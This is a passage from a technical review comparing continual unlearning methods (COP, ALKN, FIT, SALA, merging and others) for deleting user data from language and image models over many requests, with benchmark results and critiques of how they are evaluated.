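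Larger models may withstand more requests. With plain gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B still scored 0.62 and 0.68 after 60 requests, but both scores fell to zero by the 180th.

Lu and colleagues ran a shorter test of DareU, deleting their 400 TOFU questions in five rounds of 80. In every round, the model's output overlapped with the deleted answers about as much as a retrained model's did, and its overlap with the remaining answers stayed fairly high. They report these results only as curves, so readers can't tell how much the error grew from the first round to the fifth.

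### Removing image concepts one at a time

Lee and colleagues compared sequential and joint removal in a version of Stable Diffusion that could draw 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, with classifiers that recognised over 98% of them. They removed 12 styles or 12 objects, either one after another or together. For joint removal, they went back to the original model at each request and removed everything requested so far.

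Sequential removal worked well for the first concept. After a few more, the model could no longer draw many of the styles and objects it was supposed to keep, and after 12 it produced no meaningful pictures. Joint removal preserved far more of these styles and objects. Neither version produced the removed concepts, but this is weak evidence for sequential removal because the test counts any picture in which the classifier doesn't detect the removed concept as a success, even if the picture is meaningless.

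The distance between the updated and original parameters grew with every sequential removal but stayed nearly constant under joint removal. Lee and colleagues call this distance parameter drift, though they measure it from the original model and not from a retrained one. To check whether sequential removal simply took more steps, they stopped both versions as soon as removal was 99% accurate. Each needed 2,100 steps for six concepts, but the sequential model's parameters had still moved much farther, and the researchers don't know why.

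One plausible reason is that each sequential run targets only the newest concept, so nothing reverses the unneeded changes that earlier runs made. Chained Newton updates have the same weakness. Restarting takes more steps, however. The joint version took 300 steps for one concept, 400 for two, and 800, 700, 1,300 and 2,100 for three, four, five and six. A service that restarted at each of the six requests would take 5,600 steps in total, compared with 2,100 for the sequential version.

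To explain why distance matters, Lee and colleagues expand the loss L on retained concepts around the original parameters. If an update moves the model by d and H is the Hessian there, the loss changes by at most about

‖∇L‖‖d‖ + ½‖H‖‖d‖².

They estimated the curvature by moving the parameters in random directions, and found it very small nearby and larger farther away. But a random direction among millions will mostly miss the few steep ones, and unlearning does not move the parameters in a random direction. The bound supports keeping d small, but it cannot be used to predict how many concepts a model can lose before it collapses.

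### Limiting which parameters change

If most of the damage comes from changing the model too much, a service can update only part of it for each request. Lee and colleagues tried this by ranking every parameter by the size of its value times its gradient, then updating only the top few per cent.

ALKN also tries to give each request different parameters. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the deleted data, so that the copy knows the data better, and then subtracts a multiple of the change:

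wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − λ(w′ − wₜ₋₁),

where w′ is the fine-tuned copy and λ is a chosen strength. Ordinary fine-tuning has a loss that cannot fall below a fixed level, so this avoids the runaway steps of gradient ascent. During the fine-tuning, ALKN keeps a score for each parameter. The score rises when the gradients on deleted and retained data have the same sign, and falls if an earlier request already changed that parameter a lot. Only parameters with high scores move, and those that earlier requests used move more slowly.

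ALKN also gives less weight to words that the model has already partly forgotten, which directly addresses the problem of Ben's messages. The weight of a word with probability p is σ(k(p − 1)), where σ is the logistic function and k is a constant. With k = 4, a word at p = 0.95 has a weight of 0.45, and a word at p = 0.05 has a weight of 0.02.

FIT selects whole layers to update. For each request, it switches off one layer at a time, measures how much the loss on the deleted text changes, and updates only the quarter of the layers with the largest changes. It also chooses between gentler and harsher unlearning methods according to how strongly the text affects the loss. When Xu and colleagues removed the layer selection, the scores after 300 requests fell from 0.73 and 0.71 to 0.40 and 0.48. Without the choice of method, they fell to 0.14 and 0.07.

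FIT's third component is harder to reconcile with a right to deletion. It compares each new request with earlier ones and skips passages that resemble text it has already unlearned, unless leaving them out noticeably changes the loss. This avoids repeated damage to common words. But the service never processes part of what someone asked it to delete, and it must keep the earlier texts, or numerical summaries of them, for comparison.

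Small changes are also easier to undo. People often compress a model by rounding its parameters to 16 possible values. If those values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, they are 0.133 apart, and a change of 0.03 survives the rounding for fewer than one parameter in four. The compressed model may then reproduce what the full model had unlearned. Further training on unrelated text can have the same effect. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, FIT kept the highest forgetting score both after compression and after training on a mixture of retained and unrelated text. They argue that an update has to be large enough to resist recovery and small enough to leave the rest of the model intact.

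### Projecting updates away from earlier deletions

A service can also control the direction of an update. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) does this with COP, which can be added to most other unlearning methods.

A layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a matrix W. If an update changes W by ΔW, the layer's output for an earlier deleted text changes by ΔWx, where x is the input that text produces. COP stores the main directions of such inputs as the columns of a matrix V and replaces each gradient G by

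G(I − VVᵀ).

For any x in the span of the stored directions, (I − VVᵀ)x = 0, so the update doesn't change the layer's response to the old text. It therefore can't restore that text or reduce the model's ability by suppressing it further.

Suppose Ana's text produced the input (1, 0) and Ben's produces (0.6, 0.8). For Ben's request, COP keeps only the part of his input that is perpendicular to Ana's, (0, 0.8). A step of the same size then changes the response to his text by 0.64 times as much as it would without the projection.

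Belieni and colleagues prove that the model's output for a deleted text never changes again if every layer input from that text lies in the span of the stored directions and the service projects the final change to every trainable parameter. Their experiments meet these conditions only approximately, because they store at most 256 directions per layer for each request and the optimiser alters each step after the projection.

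The table shows Llama-3.2-1B after five deletion requests of 40 TOFU questions each. Ability is the harmonic mean of scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts. Recall is the share of tokens in the deleted answers that the model still predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.599 for ability and 0.97 for recall.

| Method | Ability | Ability with COP | Recall | Recall with COP |
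|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| SimNPO, a variant without a reference model | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Training on "I don't know" answers | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

COP preserved more ability than the original method in every case, and the improvement was largest where the original method had collapsed. Without a retrained model for comparison, it is hard to judge whether a recall of 0.63 is too high, because some tokens are easy to guess.

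Some of COP's apparent benefit comes from tuning. COP changes nothing at the first request, because there is nothing yet to protect, so any difference at that point must come from the settings or from chance. Belieni and colleagues tuned the versions with and without COP separately. When a 3-billion-parameter model had to forget real people, NPO's overlap with the deleted answers after the first request was 0.28 without COP and 0.04 with it. Their finding that NPO forgets considerably more with COP is therefore weak evidence that projection helps. The slower decline in ability from one request to the next is better evidence.

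The method also leaves fewer directions available for updates after each request. Many of the 1B model's layers take 2,048 inputs, so eight requests that each used their full allowance of 256 directions would leave none for later updates in those layers. A lower allowance delays this but protects earlier deletions less well. The stored directions are also a hidden state derived from deleted data.

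Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation Control Unlearning*, apply a similar idea to a small add-on module. They train the module so that its effect on the model's weights is close to a rotation, changing W to (I + C)W with Cᵀ = −C, and penalise changes that interfere with the previous request's rotation. A detector then sets how much of the rotation to apply to each question. The original weights stay frozen, as in O³, so anyone who obtains them has the model as it was before any unlearning.

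Lee and colleagues use projection to protect what the image model should keep. Removing a style does the most harm to styles whose names are closest to it in the model's text representation, so they asked a language model for concepts similar to the target and removed the directions for those concepts from the gradient. This preserved related styles and objects best in the main experiments. With a larger image model and a different removal method, merging did better than projection, and combining the two did better still.

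### Staying close to an earlier model

The most direct way to limit movement is to add a penalty to the unlearning loss, such as

λ‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²,

which makes each change costly. It does not stop 12 small changes from adding up in the same direction, because the penalty starts afresh from the latest model each time. In Lee and colleagues' tests, such penalties reduced the distance from the original model and preserved more of its abilities, but not as many as merging did.

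To merge, the service unlearns each concept separately from the original model, keeps only the largest parameter changes from each run, and averages them. Damage from one run therefore doesn't carry over to another. But averaging also shrinks each change, and a concept comes back if its change falls below the threshold needed to remove it. Forgetting tends to be all or nothing. When Lee and colleagues moved gradually from the original model to one that had unlearned a concept, the pictures stayed the same for much of the way, and then the concept suddenly vanished. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a language model. Applying less than 30% of the rotation had no effect on its results on a set of science questions, and applying 50% had the full effect.

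DareU keeps the unlearned model close to the original in behaviour rather than in parameters, by penalising differences between the two models' word probabilities on retained data. The service therefore has to keep the original model, which still contains what it learned from all the deleted data, for as long as requests arrive.

### Targets estimated once and reused

None of these methods has a definite stopping point, whereas unlearning in a convex model can stop at the minimum that retraining would reach. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a stopping point for each record. Its method, SALA, estimates two bell curves for every record before any deletion request arrives. One describes the log-odds of the right answer in models trained on the record, and the other in models trained without it.

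When someone leaves, SALA switches that person's records to the second curve and adds a penalty of

((s − m)/v)²

to whatever unlearning method the service uses. Here s is the current log-odds, v is the curve's standard deviation, and m is its mean plus a small random shift, which keeps the results from clustering too tightly. The run stops once, for example, 95% of the records are within two standard deviations of their targets. A record that is already partly forgotten needs only a small push, so this also guards against cascading degradation.

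The usual way to estimate such curves is to train dozens of models on different parts of the data. Xiao and colleagues use a single training run. Partway through, they split the data between two models, so that each record is in one model's data and missing from the other's. At the end, they average the two models into the one that the service will use. The service can reuse the targets for every later request, and storing them takes only four numbers per record.

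The method reduced the record-by-record mismatch with retraining by up to 87%. Under simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues calculated that the mismatch should be at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured about 0.11, so the assumptions did not hold exactly.

In a long stream, the targets also go out of date. Ben's second curve describes models that have not seen his records but may have seen Ana's. If her records are deleted first and their messages were similar, a retrained model would contain less information about Ben than his target implies. The stored correction vectors of Qiao and colleagues have the same flaw. A few deletions from a large dataset will hardly matter, but deleting the records of a group of similar people together might.

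### When two papers test the same method

Published results for ALKN and O³ differ greatly, so the table shows them together. It gives the ability score before any unlearning, after the first request and after the fifth. RWKU is a benchmark about real people whom the model learned about during its original training.

| Method and tester | Model and data | Before | After 1 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
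| ALKN, Wuerkaixi and colleagues | Phi-1.5, TOFU | 0.524 | 0.513 | 0.453 |
| ALKN, Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, TOFU | 0.599 | 0.534 | 0.004 |
| ALKN, Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU | 0.667 | 0.436 | 0.040 |
| ALKN, Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, RWKU | 0.497 | 0.070 | 0.156 |
| O³, Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, TOFU | 0.599 | 0.598 | 0.576 |
| O³, Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, RWKU | 0.497 | 0.273 | 0.062 |

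Wuerkaixi and colleagues deleted four authors per request and Belieni and colleagues only two, so request size does not explain why ALKN did worse in the later study. In two of that study's three tests, much of the loss came at the first request, before any error could accumulate, which suggests that ALKN's settings did not suit those models. On the 1B model, most of the loss came later, which looks like accumulation. ALKN had mixed results in Xu and colleagues' test. After 300 requests, its exam score was 62.2, less than four points below the reference, but its forgetting and ability scores had declined steadily.

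The ability scores are also not quite comparable, because each study averages different tests. The scores in the table are harmonic means, which are close to zero if any one component is. For example, a model with component scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.001 gets 0.003.

O³ kept its ability on TOFU largely by forgetting little. After five requests, the 1B model still predicted 84% of the tokens in the deleted answers, down from 97%. On RWKU, O³ forgot much more and lost most of its ability. Both results depend on the detector, which decides for each question whether the add-on module should answer. A service considering either method should therefore test it on its own model and data, with about as many deletion requests as it expects to receive.

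### Does the order of requests matter?

The order of deletions can affect the result of repeated fine-tuning, unlike that of restarted Newton updates, because each run starts from a model that earlier runs have changed. Projection adds another order effect. In the example with Ana and Ben, the update for whoever leaves second is reduced to 0.64, although their texts are otherwise treated equally.

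The experiments above give little idea of how large such effects are. Belieni and colleagues processed the requests in the same order for every method and used a single random seed. In their test on real people, the ability score under gradient ascent was 0.482 after the third request, 0.004 after the fourth and 0.366 after the fifth. The fourth group may have been unusually harmful to unlearn, or the model may have been so close to collapse that any group would have had a similar effect. Running the same groups in several orders would distinguish these explanations and show whether people who ask late get weaker deletion than people who ask early.

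### What the benchmarks leave out

Forgetting scores are usually averages over all requests so far. If one person's data fully returns after five equal requests, the average moves by only a fifth of the difference between the scores for remembered and forgotten data. The average can also match a retrained model's even when the results for individual records differ. For example, if a retrained model gives two deleted answers a probability of 0.5 each, an updated model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average. Xiao and colleagues found that methods with a small average gap from the retrained model often had large gaps for individual records, and that an attack designed to detect unlearned records worked better where these gaps were larger.

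Such attacks are uninformative on some benchmarks. On TOFU, an attack that tries to separate deleted questions from unseen ones scored 0.997 out of 1 against Lu and colleagues' retrained model, which had been trained on neither set. The two sets evidently differ in some other way, so a high score on TOFU doesn't show that an unlearned model has retained deleted data.

Test results also depend on how the questions are worded. Before any unlearning, the model reproduced 91% of the reference wording when asked the original TOFU questions and 52% when asked paraphrases. A test that uses only the original questions may miss facts that the model would still produce in response to other questions. Belieni and colleagues tested only on the questions they had used for unlearning and did not try to recover the deleted content. They warn against treating COP as certified deletion or as sufficient for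 legal compliance.

RWKU tests whether a model can forget everything about a famous person, whom thousands of documents may mention. If the author of one such document asks for deletion, a model retrained without it would still learn about the person from the others. Success on RWKU therefore shows that a method can suppress a topic, which is different from removing one user's records, though it may be what a court or safety team wants. The ability scores on RWKU are also inflated. After the first request, most methods scored above the original model's 0.497, with NPO reaching 0.706, because they train on questions that make up part of the ability test.

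The message service's 2,080 requests are about seven times as many as in the longest of these experiments, and its users' messages would overlap in ways that data about invented authors does not. But if the service had only fine-tuned a language model on those messages, it might be able to repeat the fine-tuning without the deleted data instead of unlearning repeatedly. In Lu and colleagues' TOFU experiment, repeating the fine-tuning took 20 minutes on one GPU, compared with eight for DareU.
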